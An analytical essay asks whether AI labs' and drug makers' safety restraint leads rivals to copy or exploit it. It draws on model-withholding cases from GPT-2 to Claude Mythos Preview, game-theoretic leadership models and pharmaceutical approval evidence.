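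Holding back GPT-2 does not seem to have lost OpenAI its lead. Nvidia trained a model five times as large within six months, but it could have done so just as easily if OpenAI had released everything. AI researchers usually gave their models away, so OpenAI lost no sales either. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, others had released larger ones, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* presents the decision as the planned end of the staged release, but the employee whom Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to it.

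Some large companies continued to withhold models afterwards. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft soon did the same with a language model with 17 billion parameters. Shevlane attributes these decisions to concern about risk and notes that big companies have review procedures that can stop a release. But he could not interview the researchers involved, and both companies may also have had commercial reasons to withhold the models.

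### Google, Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT

Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had let only a small number of people use its chatbot, LaMDA. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. Dario Amodei later said he had worried about starting an arms race and that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

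When OpenAI released ChatGPT, its managers apparently thought that one of their two careful competitors was about to launch, so they may not have been taking advantage of those competitors' caution. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

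Anthropic disclosed only afterwards that it had chosen to wait, so its restraint could not have reassured Altman. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would probably have rushed then instead. A public promise to wait might have calmed OpenAI, or it might have shown Altman that the market was still open.

Anthropic did lose ground by waiting to release Claude. It launched the model a few months after ChatGPT and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI already had similar projects under way and might have won the early market anyway. But Anthropic's experience is a warning that a company can fall behind even if it continues its research, because customers bring in money and attention that help it build the next model.

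Google at first defended its caution. In December 2022, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong.

Internally, Google was already changing its plans. Pichai declared a "code red", and a panel of executives that reviews new technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a reprint of a New York Times report from January 2023, describes an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products and a search engine with chatbot features. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search engine, but Google set a lower standard for other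 products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output instead of preventing it.

The Times, as quoted in the forum post *NYT*, also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. Altman, whose company had rushed out ChatGPT two months earlier, called this disappointing and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. According to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release products.

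Google had been careful, but became less so because a competitor released a chatbot first. The evidence for this is good, since Google changed its plans within weeks and ChatGPT was the stated reason for its code red. But the presentation records Google's intentions and does not show that Bard was less safe than a later version would have been.

Google had other reasons for its earlier caution besides safety. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also reduce the need to click through search results, which is how Google makes its money. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* adds that once ChatGPT was public, it would take much of the criticism Google had feared, and people would learn to be skeptical of chatbots. Google now had more to lose by waiting and less to risk by launching,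 so it might have released a chatbot then even with the same safety standards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, it found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. The model could also write code to exploit the flaws it found, and succeeded on the first attempt in 83.1 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

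About 50 organizations got access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. They included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which compete with Anthropic in parts of the AI business. Quartz reported that the main partners had to agree to use the model only for defense.

Anthropic was ahead, but its lead varied by test. Mythos Preview scored 82 percent on a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by just 0.2 points on graduate-level science questions. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected competitors to release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would have such models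 in 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

That article, dated June 2, also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 passes some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that Anthropic had been deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also be diverted. That may explain how Anthropic could release the model so soon, because it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it could launch sooner by giving up some precision. Outsiders can't rule out that commercial pressure also played a part.

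Holding back the model did not slow Anthropic's research. Nine weeks after announcing the first version, Anthropic gave Glasswing partners an upgrade, Mythos 5, alongside Fable 5. In Armstrong's race model, the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. Anthropic's caution cost it revenue, but it kept most of its lead.

### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

On the surface, OpenAI's response fits the view that one lab's caution encourages caution in others. Axios's article on Anthropic's announcement cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was finalizing a model similar to Mythos and planned to offer it only to a small set of companies. By June, OpenAI was vetting security researchers and had given some of them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions than the one available to the public.

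OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic. Axios added the news about OpenAI in an undated update, so OpenAI may have settled its plan after hearing Anthropic's. It could also have heard of Mythos before April 7, because Anthropic had left draft documents about the model in a publicly accessible data store. OpenAI also had a reason to let people know that it was close behind.

The case that OpenAI chose independently is stronger. It planned to use an existing program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a company doesn't develop a comparable model in a few days. Its staff could recognize the danger of an expert hacking tool without Anthropic's help. In June, Axios reported that Anthropic was working on a formal trusted-access program, which OpenAI already had, so if either company copied the other's method of vetting users, it was more likely Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement may have made OpenAI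 stricter or quicker, but showing that would require knowing whether OpenAI had previously meant to release its model more widely.

Government pressure soon made it even harder to tell whether rivals were following Anthropic's example. Anthropic had briefed federal agencies about Mythos Preview before its launch. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both returned on July 1. According to Conner's article on the new licensing system, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That request was the direct cause of OpenAI's restraint, which had little to do with Anthropic's example.

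### Is withholding just publicity?

Critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of withholding models to make them look impressive. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, and that they claimed GPT-2 was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking media hype. Seven years later, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found "elements of a publicity stunt" in both companies' announcements. It pointed out that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model outperformed the competition, and could build excitement as it prepared a commercial version.

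The objection is partly right. OpenAI's staff wanted attention for the idea of withholding models, and Anthropic's warning also advertised its model's abilities. But as Shevlane observes, a lab can hardly warn people about a new danger without seeming to claim a breakthrough, since both depend on the model doing something new. An honest warning would therefore be hard to distinguish from a boast at first.

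Later evidence can help tell them apart. In April, developers had not yet fixed 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Anthropic had not reported how many were genuine. By June, Glasswing's partners had reportedly used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners are separate companies with their own software to protect, but Anthropic reported the total. By the end of 2019, much less evidence supported OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. That doesn't show OpenAI was insincere, since it had called its decision an experiment from the start.

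The leader's sincerity may not matter much to competitors. If withholding a model brings good publicity, other companies have a selfish reason to do it too. But the publicity can also attract people like Leahy, who want to build whatever a famous company refuses to release.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In the cases so far, the companies finished their models and then limited who could use them. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI instead paused training its most capable models. A competitor working at its usual pace could have gained only about eleven days, or about 6 percent of a six-month lead. That is too little to tempt most trailing competitors to change their plans.

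Competitors also can't see a pause in training unless the company announces it or someone leaks it, whereas they can see when a company announces a model but doesn't sell it. The heads of the biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace that same month, so even if another lab had slowed down in those eleven days, OpenAI's pause would be only one possible reason. A longer pause, announced in advance, would be a much better test of whether competitors follow or speed up.

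### Why some rivals held back

The three withheld releases differ in several ways that might explain how competitors behaved.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | LaMDA and the first Claude (2022) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | About six months until a full-sized public copy | Unclear, probably small | 6 to 18 months, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Evidence of danger | Disputed | Known errors and offensive output | Working attacks on real software |
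| Could a rival hold back and still benefit? | Companies could, but replicators wanted to share a model | Hardly, because the prize was a mass market | Yes, by selling to vetted customers |
| Government pressure | Little | Google expected scrutiny | Strong from June |
| Rivals' response | Most companies held back, but two groups released full-sized models | OpenAI launched, then Google did | OpenAI restricted its strongest cyber model |

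The size of the frontrunner's lead doesn't predict well which rivals held back. Hugging Face and Salesforce were both months behind OpenAI in 2019, but of the two, only Hugging Face held back. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2, which may help explain OpenAI's restrictions in 2026. But AI21 and Zellers held back in 2019 even though they thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Government pressure cannot explain their decisions either, though it helps explain the limits on GPT-5.6.

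Whether a competitor also held back probably depended mostly on how much it had to give up. Nvidia could withhold its large model and still sell chips to anyone who used its code. In 2026 OpenAI could charge banks, software makers and security firms for a model that it kept from the public. No such compromise is possible with a consumer chatbot, because restricting it to a few vetted customers leaves the mass market to somebody else. Google accepted that loss until ChatGPT threatened its search business.

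Salesforce only partly fits this explanation. It could have published its research and withheld CTRL, as Nvidia had done with its model a month earlier, but it argued that releasing the model would help scientists reproduce the results and find defenses. Beliefs about openness mattered as well as money. Visible danger was also greatest for Mythos Preview, and there are too few cases to separate its influence from that of profit.

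If this explanation is right, restricted access should spread among companies that sell their models as an online service, since they can check who uses a model and still charge for its use. Companies that publish their models for anyone to download would have to give up that business to restrict access, and their releases can't be taken back.

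## When followers copy a careful example and when they exploit it

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, several developers held back their own versions, while two students released a copy because OpenAI had not released the original. Economists have modeled both responses. In some models, a leader's restraint gives followers information about the danger, while in others it changes how much they gain by being careless.

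### Why a rival might follow

The argument from example has three premises. The leader knows more than its followers about how dangerous the technology is. Caution puts the leader at a disadvantage, so it wouldn't take precautions against a small danger. The followers would also suffer if the technology caused harm. If all three hold, a follower that sees the leader take precautions should conclude that the danger is serious and become more careful.

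Any of these premises can fail. Anthropic could test Mythos Preview's hacking ability directly when most rivals had no comparable model, but a leader loses that advantage once followers build their own. (Drug makers can also learn from a rival's failed trials.) A statement about safety takes almost no effort to make, so it proves little. The harm from a careless product may fall on people with no connection to the company that made it.

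The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the follower gains more from its own precautions than it loses by taking them. Otherwise, a company can fully believe a leader's warning and still decide it is better off doing nothing.

### A small version of Hermalin's model

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks how a leader can get rational people to follow when it has reasons to mislead them. As *Leading the Ignorant* describes the model, a team's leader privately knows how much a project will return and benefits from the others' effort. The leader wants them to work hard on any project, so they can't take its word that this one is worthwhile. It can convince them by visibly working harder itself when the return is high.

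Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, modeled this idea as a two-player game. Each player either keeps 40 pence or contributes it. A contribution pays each player the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence, and only one player, the leader, knows which. The contribution can represent a precaution that protects both companies, and the amount it pays can represent the size of the danger.

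| Value of a contribution to each player | Neither contributes | Only the leader contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pence | 40 each | Leader 0, follower 40 | 0 each |
| 30 pence | 40 each | Leader 30, follower 70 | 60 each |
| 60 pence | 40 each | Leader 60, follower 100 | 120 each |

Without any information, the follower expects a contribution to return 30 pence on average, so it keeps its 40. If it sees the leader contribute, it can rule out a value of 0, because the leader would have lost 40 pence. The two remaining values average 45 pence, so the follower contributes too. The leader foresees this and contributes even when the value is only 30, because it then earns 60 pence instead of 40.

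At a value of 30, the follower pays 40 pence to get 30 back, which it would not do if it knew the value. If it knew, it would contribute only at 60, whatever the leader did. The leader's example changes the follower's behavior only because the follower does not know the exact value. If this carries over to companies, a leader that publishes detailed evidence of a moderate danger could give selfish rivals less reason to copy its precautions than if it took them without publishing the evidence.

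Potters and colleagues tested the game on 192 students, who played 18 rounds with changing partners. When only the leader knew the value, followers copied a contribution 80.6 percent of the time and otherwise gave nothing. At a value of 30, leaders contributed 75 percent of the time if the follower could see their choice and 15 percent if not. Total contributions were about 50 percent higher when the leader visibly went first.

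When both players knew the value, having one go first did not raise total contributions. At a value of 30, followers copied only a third of the leaders' contributions, and they never contributed if the leader had not. Some followers clearly wanted to return a favor, but there were too few of them to raise the total.

Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, also tested Hermalin's model, but found that example works more through reciprocity than through information. Potters and colleagues suggest this is because the game was more complicated and the players met repeatedly, which gave them more chances to return favors. Rival companies also meet repeatedly, so this experiment may be the better guide to their behavior.

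### How far followers match the leader

Most experiments on leading by example leave out private information. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. Every contribution is worth more to the group than it costs, but returns less to the giver than they put in. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, whatever the others did.

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data from 14 studies in which a randomly chosen group member contributed first. Groups without a leader gave 37.9 percent of their money, and groups with one gave 50.7 percent. In the 11 studies that included both kinds of group, giving was 11 to 13 percentage points higher with a leader.

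Followers only partly matched their leader. Leaders gave 59.6 percent and followers 47.8 percent. When a leader gave 10 points more, followers gave about 7 points more. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, similarly finds that followers contribute about 79 percent of what the leader does. The leader therefore ends up with less money than its followers, and few people are willing to lead.

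This is good evidence that leading by example can work even when the leader knows nothing the followers don't. It is weaker evidence about competing companies, because nobody in these games could take the whole market by giving less, unlike in the 2026 race experiment. The effect of example is also fairly weak. In experiments by Gürerk and colleagues, rewards and punishments raised contributions more than example did, and adding example to them didn't raise contributions further. A company can seldom punish its rivals, but a regulator or a large customer can.

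### When restraint leaves room for others

The argument that followers exploit a careful leader depends on one player's contribution reducing the value of the others' contributions, which does not happen in the games Eisenkopf and Kölpin studied.

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studies a country that cuts its emissions of a global pollutant further than its own interest requires. An example with invented numbers shows why others may respond by polluting more. Suppose that, for each of two countries, the benefit of emitting one more unit is 12 minus the number of units it already emits. The harm each country suffers from one more unit equals the two countries' total emissions. If both act selfishly, each emits 4 units, because one more unit would then bring it a benefit of 8 and a harm of 8.

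Suppose the leader cuts its emissions from 4 to 2, so that total emissions fall to 6. Another unit would then harm the follower by only 6 but is still worth 8 to it. The follower therefore increases its emissions to 5, where the value and harm of another unit are both 7. As a result, the leader's cut of 2 units lowers the total by only 1.

The follower pollutes more because the leader's restraint has made the follower's own pollution less harmful to itself, not because it has misunderstood anything or become more reckless. This response depends on the harm per unit rising with the total. If every unit did the same harm, the follower would stay at 4. Hoel's general result is that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself. At worst, others increase their emissions by more than the cut, and the total rises.

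In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009), Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested a model with similar incentives. Each additional token in a shared account was worth less than the one before, so a selfish second player would give one token less for every token the first player gave, down to zero. In one version, the first player valued the account much more than the second did. In theory, the first would give 15 of their 17 tokens and the second none, and the results came close to this. First players earned 1,164 points on average and second players 1,373.

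In other versions, when first players gave little or nothing, second players often punished them by giving less than was in their own interest. Gächter and colleagues conclude that people are willing to punish a free rider but unwilling to reward a contributor. A careful company might therefore avoid provoking its rivals without gaining their cooperation. The second players in the first version valued the account so little that they would have given only 2 tokens even if the first player had given none, so the result does not show much exploitation.

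Hoel's prediction can also reverse when countries do not know how much damage the others suffer. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) models countries that each know only their own damage and will later negotiate a treaty. A country can make an unusually large cut in emissions to prove that it suffers heavily. The others then accept larger cuts in the treaty, and total emissions fall. This is Hermalin's logic applied to pollution, except that the leader reveals its own damage. The result depends on the coming negotiation, and under some treaties a country would do better to appear unharmed.

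A leader's restraint can increase harm even if followers are exactly as careful as before. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) distinguishes free riding from carbon leakage, in which polluting production moves to countries that have not cut back. Customers can move in the same way. Suppose a leader's product injures one user in 1,000 and a follower's injures three in 1,000. If the leader withdraws its product and its million customers switch to the follower's, injuries among them rise from 1,000 to 3,000. The follower has changed nothing, but an observer who looked only at the number of injuries might think it had become less careful.

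### Selling the less safe product

Followers may also choose to be less safe than the leader because the difference lets both companies charge more. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, model companies that first choose the quality of their products and then set prices. Buyers can see quality and all prefer more of it, but richer buyers will pay more for it. Production costs nothing, so if two companies offer the same quality, each undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. If one offers lower quality, it can sell to poorer buyers while the other charges richer buyers a high price.

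In the table, quality means safety. The figures follow from Shaked and Sutton's formulas if buyers' incomes range from 10 to 30 and going without the product counts as a quality of 1.

| Leader's safety | Follower's most profitable safety | Follower's revenue | Leader's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 139 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 157 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 168 |

In this example, a follower that matched the leader's safety would earn nothing, so it deliberately stays less safe. It profits from the leader's caution, but it does not cut its own safety when the leader becomes safer. As the leader's safety rises from 3 to 5, the follower's rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.9, and the gap between them roughly doubles.

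A third company changes the result. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, which leaves room for only two products. With three companies in the market, the one with the lowest quality sells nothing. Each therefore tries to avoid having the lowest quality, and all three end up offering the highest quality and making no profit. A company that foresaw this race to the top would not enter the market. Shaked and Sutton could not extend their two-company result to wider ranges of income, which leave room for more products.

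The model assumes that quality costs nothing. In practice, safety testing and slower releases are expensive, so a real follower has an additional reason to offer lower quality.

### Visible safety and hidden safety

Shaked and Sutton's model applies to safety only when buyers can tell how safe a product is. A passenger can see whether a robotaxi has a human observer in the front seat, and a chatbot's user can catch some of its errors. But the passenger can't see whether the software suppresses emergency braking, as Uber's did, and the user can't tell how well the company protects its model from theft.

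When buyers can't tell how safe a product is, a careful leader can't charge extra for safety unless buyers trust its word or an outside inspector. A careless follower can make the same claims, charge the same price and keep the money it saves by skipping precautions. This is worse than in Shaked and Sutton's model, where buyers know which product is less safe and pay less for it.

Some buyers see a safeguard as a defect. When Fable 5 passes a legitimate security question to a weaker model, the person asking gets a worse answer, so a rival with fewer safeguards offers them a better product.

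How a follower responds to a careful leader also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. If the harm falls mainly on the company itself or its customers, the follower has its own reasons to avoid it and can learn something useful from a leader that knows more. If the harm falls on strangers, the follower may still respond to a warning out of conscience, concern for its reputation or fear of the law. But if it ignores harm to strangers entirely, it is already as careless as it can profitably be, so Hoel's mechanism can't make it less careful.

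When accidents threaten the whole industry, a leader's caution can make a follower either less careful or more careful. Suppose the government bans a technology after the third serious accident. If the leader causes none, the follower can cause two without triggering the ban, as in Hoel's model. But suppose instead that one accident is enough for a ban, and that the follower can lower its own chance of causing one from 30 to 10 percent. If the leader has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident, the follower's effort raises the industry's chance of survival from 35 to 45 percent. If the leader's chance is only 10 percent, the same effort raises it from 63 to 81 percent. The follower's effort is worth almost twice as much when the leader is careful, because the leader is less likely to trigger the ban itself.

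This second case resembles what Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, calls weak-link production, where the lowest effort in a group determines everyone's result. In his example, each person gets 200 if all make a full effort and 100 if nobody makes any. Someone who makes a full effort while another does nothing gets 0. Each person does best by matching the least diligent member, so a careful leader helps only if its followers also trust one another. Such trust becomes harder as the group grows.

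The conditions that favor each response can be set side by side.

| | Followers are more likely to copy | Followers are more likely to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The leader knows more about the danger | Followers can judge the danger themselves and find it tolerable |
| Effect of the leader's care on the value of the follower's | Raises it or leaves it unchanged | Lowers it |
| Buyers | They see safety and want the safest product | They can't see safety, or some will accept less of it |
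| Who suffers | The follower, or the whole industry after one accident | Strangers, or the industry only after several accidents |

A single company can have reasons both to copy the leader's caution and to exploit it. A follower might copy the leader's visible safeguards to attract cautious customers but drop hidden tests to save money, so outsiders would need to look at more than one kind of safety measure to tell how it had responded.

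### A leader with something to gain

Rivals may suspect that a leader is being careful for commercial reasons, such as winning publicity, favorable regulation or a slower race that protects its lead. The objection is that followers would then learn nothing about the danger from its caution and have no reason to copy it.

But followers don't need to believe that the leader is selfless. Hermalin's leader has reason to mislead them, and they follow because a false example would cost it too much money. Suppose that, in the game with 40 pence, contributing also brings the leader publicity worth 20 pence. If a contribution is worth 0, the leader earns 20 pence by contributing and 40 by keeping its money. It therefore still contributes only when the contribution itself is worth something, so the follower can rely on its example.

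If the publicity is worth 50 pence, the leader contributes regardless of the value, so the follower learns nothing from the contribution, expects a return of 30 pence and keeps its 40. The same is true if the leader's private gain comes from slowing its rivals. A commercial motive makes the leader's example uninformative only when the gain alone covers the cost of caution.

Among real companies, followers don't know what the leader gains or loses by being cautious. Critics said Anthropic lost little by withholding Mythos Preview. Rivals that agreed had little reason to treat the decision as evidence of danger, though they could still examine the software flaws the model had found.

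In their theoretical paper *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, Komai and Stegeman (2010) find that followers ignore a leader that lacks credibility, and that having several leaders, or one with high costs, can restore it. In an AI race, a leader's warning would be more credible if the leader restricted its highest-earning product, or if a second lab with different commercial interests took the same costly precaution. Two labs that both wanted the publicity would add little to each other's credibility.

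## Medicines: careful leaders where the law sets a minimum

A drug maker that doubts a careful leader's warnings still has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell in the United States. The company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then on people in three phases. Phase II, which may involve several hundred patients, is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) cites an estimate that about 32 percent of phase II projects go on to phase III and 16 percent win approval.

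A follower can do only what this legal minimum requires, even if the leader has done much more. The FDA approved statins, for example, on evidence that they lowered cholesterol. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues explain in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* that a company that wanted to market one for preventing heart disease had to run large trials lasting years. Once the older statins had passed such trials, doctors had reason to expect the same of new ones, but the law still let a newcomer sell its drug on the cholesterol evidence alone.

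### Exceeding the law in order to change it

Sometimes a leader's caution changes the law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) studies a leader that adopts a cleaner technology than the law requires in order to show the government that a stricter law would be affordable.

In his model, two firms can each use a cheap technology that harms the public or a clean one that doesn't. The clean one may cost a little or a lot, but it always costs the follower more than the leader. Both firms know the cost, but the government doesn't, and it would require the clean technology only if it thought the cost was probably low. The leader can't convince the government just by saying the cost is low, because it would profit from the requirement even if the cost were high. Adopting the clean technology early is more convincing, because if it were expensive, it would cut the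 leader's profits until the government acted.

The table scales the profits in one of Denicolò's examples so that each firm earns 100 when both use the harmful technology.

| | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the harmful technology | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader is clean, at low cost | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader is clean, at high cost | 56 | 127 |
| The law makes both clean, at low cost | 156 | 25 |
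| The law makes both clean, at high cost | 127 | 14 |

If the cost is low, early adoption doesn't reduce the leader's profit in this example, and the new law then raises that profit to 156. If the cost is high, adopting early lowers the leader's profit by 44 before the law and raises it by 27 afterwards. A high-cost leader therefore gains from bluffing only if the period after the law is worth more than 1.65 times the period before it, for instance because it lasts longer. Otherwise, the government can take early adoption as evidence that the cost is low.

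When the later period is worth more than that, some leaders may bluff. Suppose the government starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the cost is low, and would act if it thought the chance was above 50 percent. By Denicolò's formula, a leader with high costs then adopts the clean technology a quarter of the time. Half of all early adopters are bluffing, and the government sometimes passes a law that does more harm than good. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody adopts early.)

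In this model, the follower copies the leader only when the government, persuaded by the leader's sacrifice, compels it to. In Hermalin's model, the sacrifice persuades the followers themselves.

Denicolò's leader wants stricter rules only to raise its rivals' costs, as people often suspect of companies that call for them. In another of his examples, the law keeps a new competitor out of the market, because entering costs 10 and would earn it 11.1 without the law but at most 8.5 with it. But the leader's motive doesn't settle whether the law is good. As long as nobody bluffs, the government acts only when a fully informed government would, so a regulator would do better to check the leader's cost figures than its sincerity.

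Denicolò gives two real examples. In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline, and it later asked California to base its standards on that gasoline. Arco supported the rules California adopted in 1992, which the industry association strongly opposed, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons and lobbied for tighter limits on these chemicals. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came.

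Both companies may also have had other reasons, since firms sometimes exceed the rules to please customers or prevent a stricter law. Denicolò presents his theory as an addition to those explanations. A company's lobbying can help show which explanation fits, because a firm trying to prevent a law is unlikely to lobby for it.

### The cost of being first through approval

A leader may also have to find out, at its own expense, what evidence the regulator wants. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) examined FDA approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007. The sample contained 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device in a new category spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer under review than the second, which implies reviews of about 28 and 21 months. The published version,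 *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of such a delay at 7 percent or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that the novelty of a technology had little to do with the delay. The delay depended more on whether companies knew what to put in an application and how the FDA would judge it. Approval times fell by about 40 percent for later entrants once the FDA had published formal guidance. This guidance can come too late to help the leaders. Companies first applied to sell drug-coated heart stents in 2002, but the FDA published its guidance only in 2008, when it had already cleared four of them, according to MedWrench's *Two eminent reasons to speed device approvals*.

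The follower here gains from the leader's work without necessarily being less careful, since it may submit equally good evidence but waste less time on the wrong kind. But the leader loses part of its lead, which makes going first less attractive, especially for a company short of money. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers.

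Earlier studies found the opposite for drugs, where early entrants had the advantage in the approval process. Stern notes, in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, that drugs are more alike than devices and that the FDA has regulated them for longer. A new drug maker therefore has less to learn about the procedure. None of these figures measures how safe the devices were, so they show which firms bear the burden of clarifying the legal minimum, but not whether followers meet it with equally safe products.

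### When a competitor's drug fails

A company that abandons a drug leaves more of the market to its competitors, but may also give them reason to doubt their own drugs. To measure which effect was stronger, Krieger followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials from 1997 to 2014, where a project is one drug for one disease. He compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when no competitor had recently failed.

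| The competitor's failed drug | Change in how often companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

On average, companies dropped 1.2 percent of their projects each quarter, so the largest effect would raise a typical rate to about 2.5 percent. Most companies still continued their projects, but the warning outweighed the opportunity. The opportunity mattered when few companies were developing drugs for the same disease. In those cases, a competitor's failure with a different mechanism made companies more likely to continue.

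Krieger describes one case in which companies gave their reasons for stopping trials. In 2018 the drug maker Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers pulled out of three trials, citing the emerging evidence on IDO.

Krieger found no increase in abandoned projects before the competitor's announcement, and his results held up when he focused on projects less likely to have failed anyway. Both findings count against the possibility that similar drugs failed around the same time without either company learning from the other. He also found that leaders and followers reacted in much the same way. If anything, leaders reacted more strongly to failures of drugs with the same mechanism.

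This is some of the best evidence that companies treat a rival's decision to drop a drug as information. But abandoning a failed drug is different from taking extra care with a good one. A follower that stops may only want to save money on a drug that probably won't work, and the study doesn't show that it would copy costly safety tests. Companies that had already reached phase III did not react to rivals' phase II failures, probably because they trusted their own results more.

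The law also makes this kind of learning easier. Companies have to register their trials publicly, so competitors know who is testing what. But in the period Krieger studied, they did not have to publish detailed results, so a company could keep worrying results to itself.

### Cerivastatin, a late and weak statin

Bayer did so with cerivastatin, sold as Baycol. The FDA approved it in June 1997, when five other statins were already on the market. At the approved doses of 0.2 and 0.3 milligrams, cerivastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 to 28 percent, about as much as the lowest dose of atorvastatin, which the FDA had approved six months earlier. Atorvastatin lowered it by 26 to 60 percent, depending on the dose.

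All statins can, in rare cases, cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that may lead to kidney failure and death. Psaty and colleagues used company documents from a Texas lawsuit to reconstruct what Bayer knew about this risk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1998 | Five of the first six US patients with rhabdomyolysis turn out to have also taken gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats |
| May 1999 | The FDA approves a 0.4 mg dose |
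| July 1999 | In a trial of 1.6 mg, about 12 percent of patients show severe signs of muscle damage in blood tests |
| August 1999 | A Bayer committee decides not to publish that trial |
| September 1999 | Bayer applies to sell a 0.8 mg dose |
| December 1999 | Bayer tells doctors not to prescribe the drug together with gemfibrozil |
| March 2000 | Bayer's scientists report internally that even without gemfibrozil, the drug is substantially riskier than other statins |
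| July 2000 | The FDA approves the 0.8 mg dose |
| August 2001 | Bayer withdraws the drug |

The first six cases were already a strong warning. Five were in patients who also took gemfibrozil, though only about 1.5 percent of cerivastatin users did. Psaty and colleagues calculate that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 220 million. A three-day study could have tested for an interaction. Outside researchers eventually ran one and found that gemfibrozil raised exposure to cerivastatin by 559 percent on average.

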